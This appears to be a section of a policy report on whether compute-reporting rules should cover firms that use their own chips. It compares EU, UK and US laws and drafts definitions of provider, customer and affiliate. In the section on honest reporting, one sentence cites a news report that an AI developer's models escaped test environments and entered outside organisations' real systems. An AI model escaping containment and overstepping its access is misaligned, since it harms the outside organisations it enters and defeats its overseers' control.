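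## How other laws treat firms that supply themselves

Long before anyone proposed rules for compute providers, lawmakers in several fields had to decide whether rules for suppliers should apply to companies that supply themselves. Such companies ran their own data centres, lent money to their own affiliates or did work in-house that they could have bought. Lawmakers' answers range from excluding these companies to treating them more strictly than anyone else, depending largely on the harm the lawmakers wanted to prevent.

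### Leaving in-house data centres out

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, requires companies in important sectors to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. It covers providers of data centre services, but recital 35 excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that a company owns and runs "for its own purposes".

NIS2 mainly addresses disruption that spreads from one company to others. When a commercial data centre fails, hundreds of customers may lose their systems, whereas the failure of a manufacturer's own data centre mostly hurts the manufacturer. This would explain the exclusion of in-house data centres, although the recital doesn't state it as the reason. The exclusion also leaves a smaller gap than it seems to, because a company in another listed sector must protect the computers it uses for its own work.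 For example, NIS2 lists social networks separately, so Meta has duties as the operator of one. A separately incorporated AI lab in Europe might count as a "research organisation", a category that includes companies doing applied research for commercial purposes.

The exclusion is legally weak. The directive's definition of a data centre service, which the EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces in *Data centre service*, describes buildings, equipment and power supply without mentioning in-house use. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that the exclusion appears only in the recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles. A company relying on the exclusion could still argue that a "service" must be provided to someone else.

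Groups of companies get no such exclusion. Hogan Lovells explains that NIS2 has no "group privilege", so a company that runs data centres only for its sister companies is probably a provider. Under the US cloud proposal, by contrast, the treatment of sister companies is in doubt. NIS2 also creates the opposite incentive, since a group could try to leave the category by moving its data centres into the same legal company that uses them.

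The group might then face the question of whether it provides cloud computing. Recital 33 counts private clouds as cloud computing and doesn't repeat the in-house exclusion. It describes a shared pool of computers that users can reserve for themselves over a network, which sounds a lot like a large AI lab's cluster. But the owner would still have to count as a provider, and it is unclear from the recital whether a company can provide a cloud to its own staff.

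NIS2 treats affiliates more flexibly when it measures a company's size. It exempts most small companies, and normally counts the staff and turnover of linked companies towards a company's size. Governments may disregard those links if the company is independent of its affiliates in the computer systems it uses and the services it provides.

### Exempting group suppliers from one form of oversight

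The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, replaces NIS2's main duties for banks, insurers and other financial companies. It deals with the risk that a financial company stops working because its own or a supplier's information and communication technology (ICT) fails. DORA defines an "ICT intra-group service provider" as a company in a financial group that "provides predominantly ICT services to financial entities within the same group".

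If a banking group's subsidiary runs data centres for the group's bank and insurer, DORA requires the bank to assess the subsidiary's risks and enter the arrangement in a register, as it would for an outside supplier. The bank also needs a written contract with the subsidiary, which must allow the bank and its regulator to inspect the subsidiary if the service supports a critical function. A group could make the US cloud proposal harder to apply to a sister company by dropping the contract between them, but a banking group that did this would break DORA.

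Under DORA, a financial group's own technology suppliers are exempt only from direct oversight by EU authorities. The authorities can designate a supplier as critical if the financial system depends heavily on it, and can then inspect it and issue recommendations. Article 31(8) exempts intra-group providers from designation. Direct oversight is meant for suppliers such as the big cloud companies, whose failure could stop many unrelated banks at once, while a group's own supplier mainly endangers that group. DORA's recitals also justify the exemption on the grounds that financial groups already monitor risk across the whole group.

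Under the same recitals, a group supplier should not be assumed to be safer than an outsider. A bank may have more control over a sister company, but may also find it harder to complain about poor service or switch suppliers.

The word "predominantly" in DORA lets a group supplier take some outside customers and keep its exemption. The law doesn't set a percentage. A company in SpaceX's position, which first supplied mainly itself and then rented clusters to competitors, would lose this kind of exemption at some point, but it would be hard to tell when.

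If a bank's own IT department runs its data centre, the bank has no supplier and no contract. DORA still requires the bank to manage the risks of its own computers and to report major incidents. The definition of a provider therefore matters much less under DORA than in the US cloud proposal, which placed duties only on providers.

### Setting a higher size limit

The United Kingdom plans to regulate large in-house data centres. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an essential service, like water or electricity. Under the UK Government's policy paper *Data centres* (updated March 2026), the rules would normally cover a data centre if its computing equipment has a rated load of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold rises to 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" data centre, defined as one "operated solely for the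 IT needs of the person who owns the data centre".

Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s would draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, excluding cooling. At that rate, 1 megawatt supplies about 800 H100s and 10 megawatts about 8,000. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 8,000 H100s roughly 22 months. Finishing it in 90 days would take 60,000, which would draw about 75 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit would therefore not exempt an in-house cluster built for frontier training. The limit is also low compared with the country's total data-centre capacity, which *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of parliament, estimates at about 2 gigawatts.

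The two limits reflect a judgement about who suffers when a data centre fails. In the committee debate *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan described capacity as a proxy for how essential a data centre is. The government's main example is a heatwave in July 2022, when two data centres serving a hospital trust failed and most clinical systems went down at three hospitals. Patients would have suffered just as much whether the trust or an outside company owned the buildings, which is a reason to include in-house facilities. One reason to include only large in-house facilities is that a factory's private data centre usually matters less to the public.

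The policy paper describes no lighter duties for an enterprise data centre that passes the limit. The owner would have to register with Ofcom (the communications regulator), manage security risks and report significant incidents, including some near misses. Ofcom could demand information, enter the premises and interview staff. Narayan said that the rules for critical suppliers could cover a data centre below the limit if an essential service depends on it. Those rules would probably not cover a purely in-house facility, because it supplies nobody else.

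As with NIS2, a corporate group might face stricter treatment than a single company. If one subsidiary owns a 5-megawatt data centre and another uses it, then on a literal reading the facility does not serve only "the person who owns" it, and the 1-megawatt limit would apply. Renting a few machines to an outsider would have the same effect.

Microsoft has raised a different objection. A company that runs a data centre only to deliver its own cloud service could face two sets of duties for the same machines, because the law already regulates the cloud service. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, Microsoft wants the bill to exclude such data centres. Duplicate duties are a real burden, but an exclusion should apply only if the other rules cover the same risks.

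The bill does not appear to have become law by the end of November 2026. According to the UK Parliament's record, the House of Commons passed it in June and a House of Lords committee was examining it in September. Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC, reports that MPs debated it again in November after the Lords added a clause on AI agents. On about 30 November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* still described it as a bill the government planned to pass. Ministers will also have to make further regulations before the data-centre duties take effect.

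### Limiting dealings between affiliates

American banking law treats a bank's dealings with companies in its own group as more dangerous than its dealings with outsiders. A bank holds deposits that the government insures, and its parent company may be tempted to have it lend that money to the group's other businesses. If the loans go bad and the bank fails, the parent can lose its investment in the bank, but the deposit insurance fund has to repay the insured depositors.

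Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1933, limits how much a bank can put at risk with affiliates, such as its sister companies. The bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain other dealings like buying the affiliate's assets, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital and surplus. The limit for all affiliates together is 20%. Loans to affiliates also need collateral.

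Section 23B, added in 1987, requires the terms of a deal between a bank and its affiliate to be "substantially the same, or at least as favorable" to the bank as those of a comparable deal with an unrelated company. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must offer the terms it would in good faith offer an outsider. The section also covers services that a bank provides to an affiliate "under contract, lease, or otherwise", so a bank can't avoid the rule by doing the work informally.

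Section 23A also has an anti-avoidance clause. If a bank lends to an unrelated company and the money goes to the bank's affiliate, the law treats the loan as one to the affiliate. The test is who benefits from the loan, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the bank meant to evade the limit.

Whether a company is an affiliate again depends on control. A company has control if it holds 25% of any class of another's voting shares, and the Federal Reserve can also find control where a company has a "controlling influence" over the other's management. Google's and Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic would not meet a 25% test like this. A regulator could consider the "controlling influence" test, but it would need evidence that the investor actually influenced decisions.

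The problem is greater when the parent isn't a financial company. A company that owns an ordinary bank generally comes under Federal Reserve supervision and has to stay out of most commercial business. Industrial banks are an exception. These state-chartered banks can have federally insured deposits, yet commercial companies such as the carmaker BMW may own them. Sections 23A and 23B apply to them too, so BMW's bank can't lend freely to the rest of BMW.

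Critics think these limits are too weak when no agency supervises the whole group. When Walmart applied in 2005 to open an industrial bank, opponents worried about its economic power and about a bank having to judge the credit of its owner's competitors and suppliers. Walmart withdrew the application in 2007. Commercial companies can still own industrial banks, but in 2021 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, began requiring certain parents of new ones to sign agreements with it. These parents must report to the FDIC every year, hold fewer than half the seats on the bank's board, and let the FDIC examine them.

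### Treating internal use as a sale

Value added tax (VAT) law can treat a firm as having made a sale when none took place. Most businesses reclaim the VAT they pay on what they buy, but a bank generally can't reclaim the tax on purchases it uses for lending, because lending is exempt from VAT. If a bank buys data processing for its lending business for €10 million plus 20% VAT, the tax costs it €2 million. If its own staff do the work, it pays VAT on the equipment and electricity but not on their labour, so the bank has a tax incentive to do the work in-house.

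Article 27 of the EU's 2006 VAT directive lets member states remove the tax advantage a business can gain by supplying itself, "in order to prevent distortion of competition". They may treat a service that a business performs for itself as "a supply of services for consideration", meaning a sale for payment. This option is available only if the business could not have reclaimed all the VAT on the same service from an outside supplier, because a business that can reclaim it all has no such advantage.

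An internal sale has no price, so the directive taxes the service at its open market value, which is what a customer would pay an unrelated supplier. If no comparable service exists, the taxable value can't be lower than the cost of providing the service. California's SB 1047 similarly priced a developer's compute at average cloud rates.

The same directive also allows the opposite treatment. Under Article 11, a member state may treat closely linked companies as a single taxable person, and sales between them are then normally ignored for VAT. The state may also adopt measures to stop companies from using this rule to avoid tax. The drafters cared about whether the tax would distort a company's choices, and they did not think that all transactions inside a group should count or that none should.

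A law that defines the parties to a supply in its own way can find two parties inside one company, even without a contract between them. Under EU VAT law, a company normally can't make a taxable sale to its own branch. But in *Skandia America* (2014), an American company supplied IT services to its Swedish branch, which had joined a VAT group in Sweden. The EU's Court of Justice held that the supply was taxable because the branch now belonged to the Swedish group for tax purposes.

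### What the comparison can and cannot support

| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | What is relaxed for self-supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Data centre providers, including those serving only their group | Providing a data centre service | A company's own in-house data centre falls outside this category |
| DORA | Financial companies, and suppliers that the EU designates as critical | Using technology, whether in-house or from a supplier | Group suppliers are exempt from designation |
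| UK bill | Operators of data centres | A rated load of 1 megawatt | The limit rises to 10 megawatts |
| Sections 23A and 23B | Insured banks, including industrial banks | A loan, sale, service or similar dealing with an affiliate | Nothing; dealings with affiliates face extra limits |
| VAT directive, Article 27 | Businesses that can't reclaim all their VAT | Performing a service for oneself, if the member state uses the option | Nothing; the tax applies as if the business had bought the service |

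These laws show that a firm can be regulated even when it has no outside customer or contract. They are weaker evidence about which approach suits AI, because the harms differ. The argument for leaving out in-house data centres is that their owner bears most of the harm when they fail. If Meta's training cluster breaks down, Meta loses money and time. But the worry about frontier training is that the cluster works and produces a dangerous model. That model could harm people who have no connection with Meta, and the risk is just as great when the cluster has no outside customers.

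DORA's exemption is also hard to transfer to American AI developers. The EU does not need to directly oversee a sister company that supplies a bank, because the bank's regulator can already inspect it under the contract. The developers have no comparable supervisor, so if their in-house providers were exempt, often nobody outside the company would have the records.

The UK sets its thresholds by electrical power, which is fairly easy to measure and hard to hide at this scale. They work well for finding data centres whose failure would matter, but not for learning what the owners use them for.

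Banking law is the closest match for the conflict of interest, but it relies on conditions that AI developers don't share. Regulators can withhold the charter and deposit insurance that a bank needs to operate, and examiners have long worked on the premises of the largest American banks. The public also backs a bank's deposits, which helps justify strict limits on what the bank does for its owner. Those limits leave a bank free to lend to everyone else, whereas a cap on how much compute a group could give its own lab would restrict the lab's main activity.

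Requiring market terms, as Section 23B does, would also do little for AI safety by itself, since a lab that pays its sister company a fair price can train the same model. It would help indirectly, because the group would have to keep records of what it had supplied in order to show that the price was fair.

VAT depends on records too. In an ordinary sale, a tax inspector can compare the seller's invoice with the buyer's refund claim, and each company has its own reasons to report the figure correctly. When a business supplies itself, both figures come from the same accounts. Inspectors can still check those figures against wages, equipment and electricity bills.

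## Definitions of provider and customer that would close the gap

The papers that proposed rules for compute providers already include parts of a broader definition. Heim and colleagues count firms such as Meta as providers even though they mostly supply compute to themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that in-house compute might come under the scheme "when it has the ability to go above the designated threshold". A company would then have duties once it held a large enough cluster, before it started a large training run.

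To turn these ideas into law, a drafter has to define "provider" and "customer" and decide how to add up compute, what to do about misleading contracts, and which company files the report. The wording below is illustrative and does not come from any bill.

### Who counts as a provider

> A provider is any person who owns, operates or controls computing capacity above the set level, whether or not that person offers it to others.

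The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers applied only to a company that "offers" infrastructure, which probably left out Meta. Under a definition based on capacity, Meta would be a provider once its capacity passed a set level.

The clause has three verbs because the company that owns the chips may not be the one that operates them or decides what to run on them. In an arrangement like Anthropic Direct, a leasing company may own the chips, a contractor may operate them, and Anthropic controls which jobs run on them, so all three would be providers. A landlord who supplies only space, power and cooling would not be a provider, because the building itself has no computing capacity.

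The threshold could be a theoretical maximum of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the level in Executive Order 14110. At 34% utilisation, a cluster of this size would need about 340 days to perform 10^26 operations. A developer could still avoid the definition by using a smaller cluster, but a frontier training run would then take most of a year or longer. The law should also state the numerical precision at which it measures speed, and should count separate buildings as one cluster if they share a training run. The American proposals of 2024 were unclear on both points.

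### Who counts as a customer

> A customer is any person for whom a provider runs a workload, including the provider itself and its affiliates, with or without a contract or payment.

Under such definitions, Meta would be both the provider and the customer when it trains a model on its own chips. Making Meta verify its own identity would be pointless, so the law has to set different duties for outside customers and for the provider's own use. The provider would check an outside customer's identity and owners. For its own work, it would record which team used the cluster, for how long and for which model, and report any training run above the threshold.

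The words "for whom" also need a definition. If Google DeepMind trains a model on its parent's chips and the parent then sells access to the model, each could say the work was for the other. The law could define a training run as "for" anyone who directs it or will control the resulting weights, so both companies would count. This would also cover a subsidiary whose own staff train a model and send the weights to a foreign parent.

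Read literally, the clause would make everyone who asks a chatbot a question a customer. The duties should therefore apply only to customers who have access to capacity above the set level or who train a model above the compute threshold. Heim and colleagues similarly exclude services that only give access to a finished model. They include some "platform" services, which combine computing power with ready-made software tools, if customers have enough freedom in how they use the hardware.

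BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to exclude platform services altogether. This would be risky for frontier training, because a cloud company could offer a managed service for training large models, including the chips and its own tools, and call it a platform. A size threshold in the law would already exempt most platform services, so the drafters would not need to exclude them by type.

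### How to add up compute

> A training run includes all operations that contribute to training the same model, whichever affiliates or providers perform them.

Under this clause, if one company in a group trained a model on text and its sister company improved it, their operations would count as one training run. The group would have to report that run if the total passed 10^26 operations, so splitting the work between companies would not keep the run below the threshold.

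Basing a rule on the total computing a group does with its chips would make little sense, because it would require constant reports that contained no information about any particular model. At 34% utilisation, the 1.58 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Google DeepMind could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days.

But it isn't always clear where one model ends and another begins. Many small companies make slight adjustments to a large model that someone else has published. Counting the original training would put these companies over the threshold immediately. But if the law never counted earlier training, a group could reset the count by passing a half-trained model from one subsidiary to another. A sensible compromise is to count earlier operations only if they were performed by the same group, or by another company under an arrangement with the group.

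A developer could also divide a run among unrelated providers. Heim and colleagues describe a customer who starts training a model with one provider and continues with another. If three providers each host a third of the run, each would count only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as the total number of operations. A developer that wants to finish in 90 days needs a cluster with a theoretical maximum of about 3.8 × 10^19 operations per second, even if it rents each cluster for only a month. Each provider would report that the developer had access to a cluster this large, and the regulator could combine the three reports.

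The regulator would still need to know the total compute used for the model, which often only the developer knows. The clause on adding up compute therefore has to bind the developer as well as its providers.

### Contracts that do not match the facts

> The regulator applies these definitions according to who in fact controls the machines and directs the work, whatever the contracts call the parties.

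Under the anti-avoidance clause, an AI lab remains a customer even if its group cancels the contract between the lab and the group's infrastructure subsidiary. A cloud company remains the operator if it rewrites a rental as a chip lease with a separate maintenance contract but continues to run the machines. If a group divides a cluster between two subsidiaries so that each holds slightly less than 10^19 operations per second, the regulator can combine their capacity as long as one company controls both.

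The regulator would not have to show that the companies meant to avoid the rule, whereas the similar clause in California's SB 1047 depended on their purpose. Purpose is hard to prove when a chip lease also has tax or financing advantages, as it usually will.

The drawback of a clause that lets a regulator look past contracts is that it would add to companies' uncertainty. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, data centres and other mostly small and medium-sized firms, complained that the 2024 proposal already gave companies no clear way to know whether they had complied. It predicted that responsible firms would collect far more information than necessary for fear of penalties. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples and by giving companies a binding answer before they sign a deal.

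The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would require providers to notify Commerce of any significant change in their business operations or corporate structure, without waiting for the annual certification. A similar duty here would help with enforcement, because the regulator would find out soon after a group moved its chips into a new subsidiary.

### One report when several companies share the work

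> The company that operates the cluster and keeps its usage logs files the provider's report. Every other provider of the same capacity must give that company the information it needs for the report.

The definition of a provider is broad, so three companies might have to report the same chips. One of them might be a financing vehicle that has no staff and no information about which model the chips are training.

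The 2024 proposal divided the work in a similar way. A reseller could adopt the identification programme of the company whose cloud it resold, if the two agreed. Even so, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the proposal demanded the same information from companies in very different positions. Often only the reseller has the customer's name and payment details. Resellers also guard their customer lists, because the owner of the machines could use them to sell directly to the same customers.

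The companies should not be allowed to choose which of them reports, since a group could pick a subsidiary that couldn't pay a fine. The owner of the chips and the developer should remain liable if the operator fails to file. Investors in a chip-leasing vehicle would then have a reason to write the reporting duty into the lease.

### Four tests of control

These definitions depend on which companies count as affiliates. The simplest test is ownership of more than half of a company's shares. This test is clear and easy to check, but under it Anthropic would not count as an affiliate of Amazon or Google, even though their stakes in it are worth billions of dollars.

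The 2024 proposal used a 25% test to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the individuals behind it. That test serves a different purpose from a majority test, even though its threshold looks stricter, because the concern here is a company that supplies compute to a developer and also owns part of it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition read the 25% test as also covering people who control a company that holds a 25% stake in the customer, and pointed out that this information is often private. A provider would find it much easier to declare its own investments in its customers.

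The proposal also counted anyone with "substantial control" over a customer, whatever their shareholding. Commerce did not define the phrase and asked for comments on what it should mean. A regulator could look at board seats, vetoes over spending, and contracts that decide where a developer may train its models. This test reflects actual control better than a percentage does, but it requires a lot of evidence, and two regulators could reach different answers on the same facts.

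Under an economic dependence test, the regulator would check whether one company relies on the other for most of its business. The test would cover a small cloud company that owns no shares in its only large tenant but could not repay its loans without the rent. The result depends heavily on how the regulator measures dependence. A large cloud company might earn 5% of its revenue from a developer and appear independent, even though one of its campuses serves only that developer. The test should therefore apply to each facility as well as to the whole company.

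No single test works well, partly because the definitions serve two purposes. Regulators need to identify companies that act as one, so that they can add up their compute, and companies with a stake in each other's success, so that they can judge how far to trust a provider's report. A majority test combined with a test of substantial control suits the first purpose. For the second, the law could define a separate category of linked providers, covering any provider that holds at least 10% of a developer's shares (with or without votes), receives a share of its revenue, or reserves more than half of a facility for it. Keeping the two categories separate matters more than the exact figures.

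### A partner with a 20% stake

Suppose a cloud company owns 20% of an AI developer in non-voting shares. It also owns and operates a campus with a theoretical maximum of 4 × 10^19 operations per second, which it has promised to that developer alone for five years. The developer uses its own chips and staff to run a cluster with half that capacity in a rented building.

The developer trains a model on the partner's campus for about 60 days, using 7 × 10^25 operations. It then moves the model to its own cluster and uses another 5 × 10^25 operations over about 85 days, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Both durations assume 34% utilisation.

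| Test | Does it link the partner to the developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the shares | No | The stake is 20% |
| The 2024 proposal's 25% test | No | The stake is too small, and the test looks for individuals |
| Substantial control | Perhaps | The answer depends on vetoes and other contract terms |
| Economic dependence, by facility | Yes | The developer is the campus's only user |

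Under the illustrative wording, the regulator learns of the run whichever test the law uses. The partner is a provider because it owns and operates the campus. The developer is the partner's customer and is both provider and customer for its own cluster. The partner reports the campus and the 7 × 10^25 operations in its logs, and the developer reports the total.

The partner's stake gives it a reason to overlook a false total. Classing it as a linked provider would let the regulator ask for an outside audit of the campus logs. Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny of close partnerships and a scheme for whistleblowers. For the longer term, they suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and antitrust action against the partnerships most likely to encourage collusion. These longer-term measures are much harder to apply to Meta, because it would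 have to sell either its data centres or its AI lab.

Calling the partner an affiliate instead would cause new problems. The developer and the partner might have to share information about their training plans to add up their compute, even though they may run competing labs.

The developer's own cluster remains the weak point. The partner can confirm what happened on its campus, but no outside company has logs for the other 5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reported only 2 × 10^25 for that stage, the total would fall to 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

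### The six settings under the new wording

The table uses the same training run of 10^26 operations that was used earlier to test the 2024 proposal. It assumes that lawmakers also remove the proposal's limit to foreign persons. Otherwise, broader definitions would not affect an American developer, whether it owned or rented its computers.

Commerce probably could not remove the limit by itself. The 2024 proposal rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Heim and colleagues describe as a law for controlling transactions with foreign persons during a national emergency. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the Act lets Commerce regulate dealings solely between Americans. A company's use of its own chips is even further from a foreign transaction, so Congress would most likely need to pass a law to adopt the new definitions.

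| Setting | 2024 wording | New wording | Clause that makes the difference | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cloud | Report if the developer is foreign | Report | None; removing the foreign limit is enough | A run split into pieces too small for each provider to notice |
| Own data centre, one legal company | No report | Report | A provider need not offer compute to others, and can be its own customer | A false total with no outside record |
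| Sister company, with a contract | Probably a report if the developer is foreign | Report | Affiliates are customers | A false total agreed within the group |
| Sister company, without a contract | Unclear if the developer is foreign; otherwise no report | Report | A customer needs no contract | Work that the group does not log |
| Cloud partner with shares in the developer | Report if the developer is foreign | Report, with extra scrutiny | The category of linked providers | Collusion that an audit misses |
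| Colocation, with the developer's own chips | Probably no report | Report by the developer | A provider is anyone who owns or operates capacity | A cluster below the set level |

The new wording would require a report in all six settings, and a foreign developer could no longer avoid reporting by buying its own chips. Changing the definitions cannot fix most of the remaining gaps, because they involve false or missing information.

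The new wording could cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, which the 2024 proposal left out, by making the American parent responsible for capacity that its affiliates hold. But it would not cover a foreign group that trains models on its own chips in its own country.

### Universities, banks and public laboratories

A definition that includes anyone who owns a cluster could affect organisations that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Industry groups pressed this objection in 2024, though mostly about cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the proposal's definition of a cloud product could extend to blogging sites and online photo storage. Commerce's lowest estimate was 25 affected providers, but the coalition replied that the official business category closest to the definition contained more than 17,000 firms.

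The 2024 proposal was so broad partly because it had no size limit. The new wording applies to more kinds of relationship, but only to clusters far too large for a blogging site to qualify. BSA also thought a threshold would improve the rule and suggested applying the training reports only to foreign customers with access to about 10^26 operations. It conceded that a threshold can include harmless projects and miss powerful smaller models.

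A university's cluster or a bank's fraud-detection machines would usually be too small to count. A large facility shared by several universities might pass the limit, as might a national laboratory's supercomputer for climate or physics research. The law could require these organisations to register their location, capacity and operator once, and to report again only if they trained a model above the threshold. A laboratory that ran only climate simulations would then only have to register. Classified facilities would need a separate channel for registering and reporting.

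Exempting all universities or public laboratories would be simpler, but a company could then avoid the rule by forming a research partnership with a university and training its model there. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused to exempt small companies from the 2024 proposal for a similar reason, arguing that attackers could use the exempt providers. A size limit avoids this problem because it depends on the machines, not the type of organisation.

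*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that malicious actors can stay just below any threshold. Lowering the threshold only moves this problem, but separate limits for clusters and training runs reduce it. A developer that plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations still has to report a cluster of 10^19 operations per second, so the regulator at least knows that the cluster exists and can ask what it is for.

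### Confidentiality, duplicate reports and cost

BSA argued that the 2024 proposal would break the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law. The Act generally forbids a provider to give the government records about a subscriber without a subpoena, court order or warrant. The proposal would have required providers to hand over such records, including names, payment details and internet addresses, with no court involved. BSA added that providers could not answer some of the questions, because they cannot normally see, for instance, whether someone has stolen a customer's model weights.

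These are good objections to the proposal, but they apply to rented compute. The Act has an exception for consent, and a company that reports its own training would have difficulty claiming that it did not consent. It also knows its own security record. Extending the rule to internal use would therefore avoid two of the legal and practical problems providers had with the original. For rented compute, Congress could write an exception to the Act, or the law could require very large customers to consent to a report before they get access.

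Trade secrets are a problem in both cases. The date and size of a training run would tell a competitor a lot about a developer's plans, and ITIF expects foreign customers to leave American clouds to keep such information from the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep most data to itself and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect customers of an independent cloud, but it would not work for Meta, which would have to report itself. A company that supplies its own compute therefore has to file routine reports, and the regulator must be able to keep them secret.

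Some duplication is useful when the developer and the provider are separate companies, because a regulator can compare their records. Meta would have only one set of records, so it should be able to file one form covering its duties as both developer and provider. The regulator should also accept information that a company has already given to California or New York.

Commerce expected compliance to cost far less than the industry groups did. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Commerce estimated that verifying a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

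The bank figures come from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and banks review many things that a cloud company would not. For the cost of tracing the owners of a complicated foreign company, they are still probably a better guide than the 20-minute figure. Even at $4,500 each, reviews of 100 large customers would cost $450,000. Heim and colleagues note that the customers they have in mind run workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

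A company that uses only its own compute would have no outside customers to verify. Its main cost would be recording how many operations went into each model, which could be difficult if many teams share a cluster and move jobs around every hour. No good public estimate of this cost exists, but it is probably small compared with the cost of the cluster, because the company already needs similar records to divide its chips among teams.

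### Regulating the developer instead

The alternative is to keep the definition of "customer" unchanged and put the reporting duty on the developer. BSA proposed a version of this in 2024. A foreign customer with access to a very large amount of compute would itself notify the US government, and the cloud provider would only check that the customer had done so. BSA wanted developers to eventually report to their own governments, which would share the information with each other.

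Requiring the developer to report has several advantages. The developer knows which model it is training and how much compute it has used across all its suppliers. A provider that only checks for a notice does not have to send its customer's records to the government, so the conflict with the Stored Communications Act mostly disappears. The law is also easier to read, because "Whoever trains a model above 10^26 operations must report it" covers Meta, OpenAI and a foreign developer with its own chips without calling any company its own customer.

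If the law already requires a company like Meta to report its training runs as a developer, also requiring it to report as its own customer adds almost nothing. The broader definition of a provider is more useful because it also requires Meta to report its clusters, as Executive Order 14110 did. A regulator that knows the size of a cluster can at least tell whether the reported training run was possible.

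BSA's plan is weaker when the provider and developer are sister companies or the same company. Checking for a notice is a real safeguard when an independent cloud company refuses to start a run without one. A sister company can also check, but it takes orders from the same parent as the developer. If the provider and developer are one company, there is no separate provider to check. Heim and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to rules on developers, and want to use the provider's information to test what developers report. For internal compute, that test has to come from a source other than the provider.

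The choice also depends on existing law. A legislature starting afresh could keep the ordinary meaning of "customer", and require developers to report training runs and holders of large clusters to report them. It would still need the clauses on adding up compute and on misleading contracts, because a group can divide a training run between two developers as easily as between two customers. A legislature amending a text like the 2024 proposal would also need the wider definition of a customer, since that proposal's identity checks and record-keeping apply only to customers.

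## Checking the compute a firm supplies to itself

Under wider definitions, Meta would have to report its clusters and training runs, but it would be reporting on itself. An in-house provider can still perform two of the four roles that Heim and colleagues give to compute providers. It can secure model weights, which it has its own reasons to guard, and keep records, which it needs to divide chips among its teams. The other two roles, verifying a developer's claims and cutting off a developer that breaks the rules, become much weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company. For example, the data-centre managers who might notice a false report from Meta are Meta employees.

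### Why a provider might help to hide a training run

The worry about collusion is mainly about financial incentives. If a report led the government to delay a training run by three months, an independent cloud company might still be paid by the developer, or rent the cluster to someone else. A linked provider would share the developer's losses, and a company that trains on its own chips would bear the whole cost of the delay.

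A linked provider and a developer would have to agree to file false reports, and either could later expose the other. When a single company fills both roles, the same executives can approve both sets of figures. The company might also be able to understate its compute without lying, by deciding that a late stage of training produced a separate model or that an abandoned attempt didn't count. No outside provider would be in a position to dispute those decisions.

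Large companies also have strong reasons to report honestly. Executives who sign a false report take a legal risk, and a listed company may face claims from its shareholders. A frontier training run is hard to keep secret because many employees work on it. Big developers sometimes disclose bad news about themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic revealed its models had escaped from test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. This is limited evidence that developers would report their own compute honestly, because those organisations might have discovered the intrusions themselves, while an undeclared training run has no victim who might notice it.

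Legal penalties and damage to a company's reputation deter false reports only if someone is likely to find out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the RAISE Act's maximum fine of $1 million for a first missing report has an expected cost of $100,000, only 0.1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. There seems to be no public case of a developer falsifying a compute report, but developers have had to file very few. The collusion argument is therefore a good reason for an outside check, but much weaker evidence that companies will lie.

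### Counting operations from chips and hours

Compute accounting starts by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. At 34% utilisation, it performs about 336 trillion useful operations per second, or 2.6 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days therefore needs about 38,000 chips.

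In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimate about 60,000 chips for the same period and utilisation, but they don't give a chip speed. Their figure would fit a peak speed of about 630 trillion operations per second, or a utilisation of about 22% at 989 trillion. The difference affects any estimate based on their figure. For example, their figure implies that an in-house data centre at the UK bill's 10-megawatt limit would need about 22 months to finish the run, but with 989-trillion chips at the same utilisation it could finish in about 14.

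Heim and colleagues call the result of this calculation a theoretical compute budget. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines, such as readings from counters on the chips, memory traffic and power consumption. Both are upper limits on the compute used to train a model, because some of the operations may have served another purpose. In-house compute produces no bills, so an auditor would need the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

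Ownership records alone can't show whether a company carried out a large run. A company with 200,000 H100s at 34% utilisation could perform about 2.1 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 21 runs of 10^26 operations, or it could use the chips for something else and carry out no runs of that size.

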